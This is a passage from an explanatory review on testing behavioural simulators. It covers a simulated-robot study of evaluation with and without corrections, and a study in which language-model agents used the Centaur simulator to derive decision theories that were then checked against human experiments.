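The self-driven run came last on both measures, although it looks the most like real use. Replay wasn't clearly the best, because it led to the wrong estimator more often than the uncorrected run did.

This is because a real robot keeps seeing landmarks. In a separate experiment, a lack of corrections mattered much more than the length of the run. Runs of 80 steps still gave a correlation of 0.90 if the estimator received corrections at every step. Without any corrections, the correlation fell to 0.32, and the test picked the wrong estimator in all 24 conditions.

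The result applies to behavioural models that receive real data while in use, such as one that forecasts a customer's next click. A free run would penalise such a model for errors that the next real observation would correct. The result doesn't apply to simulated participants, who get no such corrections. The evidence comes from one simulated robot on one type of path, so the exact correlations are unlikely to hold for other systems.

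### Theories found on simulated choices

A model can fail some free-running tests and still be useful for research. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues let an automated system develop psychological theories from Centaur's choices alone. Three of them, Jagadish, Griffiths and Schulz, had also worked on Centaur.

The task was to choose between two products described by up to five ratings, some more reliable than others. The system started with two classic theories: take-the-best, in which people go by the most reliable rating on which the products differ, and tallying, in which they count how many ratings favour each product. In each of 25 rounds, language-model agents designed experiments on which the two current theories disagreed, and Centaur simulated the participants. Another agent decided which theory had done worse, and the system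 rewrote that theory.

Jagadish and colleagues then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with people. The error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing a product, and the last column gives it as a typical error in percentage points.

| Theory | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 0.110 | 33 points |
| Tallying | 0.161 | 40 points |
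| The two theories found on Centaur | 0.021 and 0.034 | 14 and 18 points |
| The two theories found on people | 0.018 and 0.018 | 13 points each |

The theories found on Centaur were far better than the classic ones and almost as good as those the same system had found with human participants. The human-based theories had an advantage because the system had developed them from these same ten experiments.

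Jagadish and colleagues argue that a simulator can be less accurate when it is used to search for theories than when it replaces participants. Centaur only had to be right about the differences between the competing theories, and the human data could then reveal any theory that described Centaur better than it described people.

The task also avoided the weakness that Namazova and colleagues had found. Each choice was independent and participants got no feedback, so Centaur couldn't drift over a session. The choices were similar to some in its training data. The result therefore isn't evidence about simulated learning experiments, where each outcome affects later choices. Jagadish and colleagues suggest using simulated choices in the early rounds and switching to people once the theories start to make similar predictions or the experiments move away from what the simulator was trained on.
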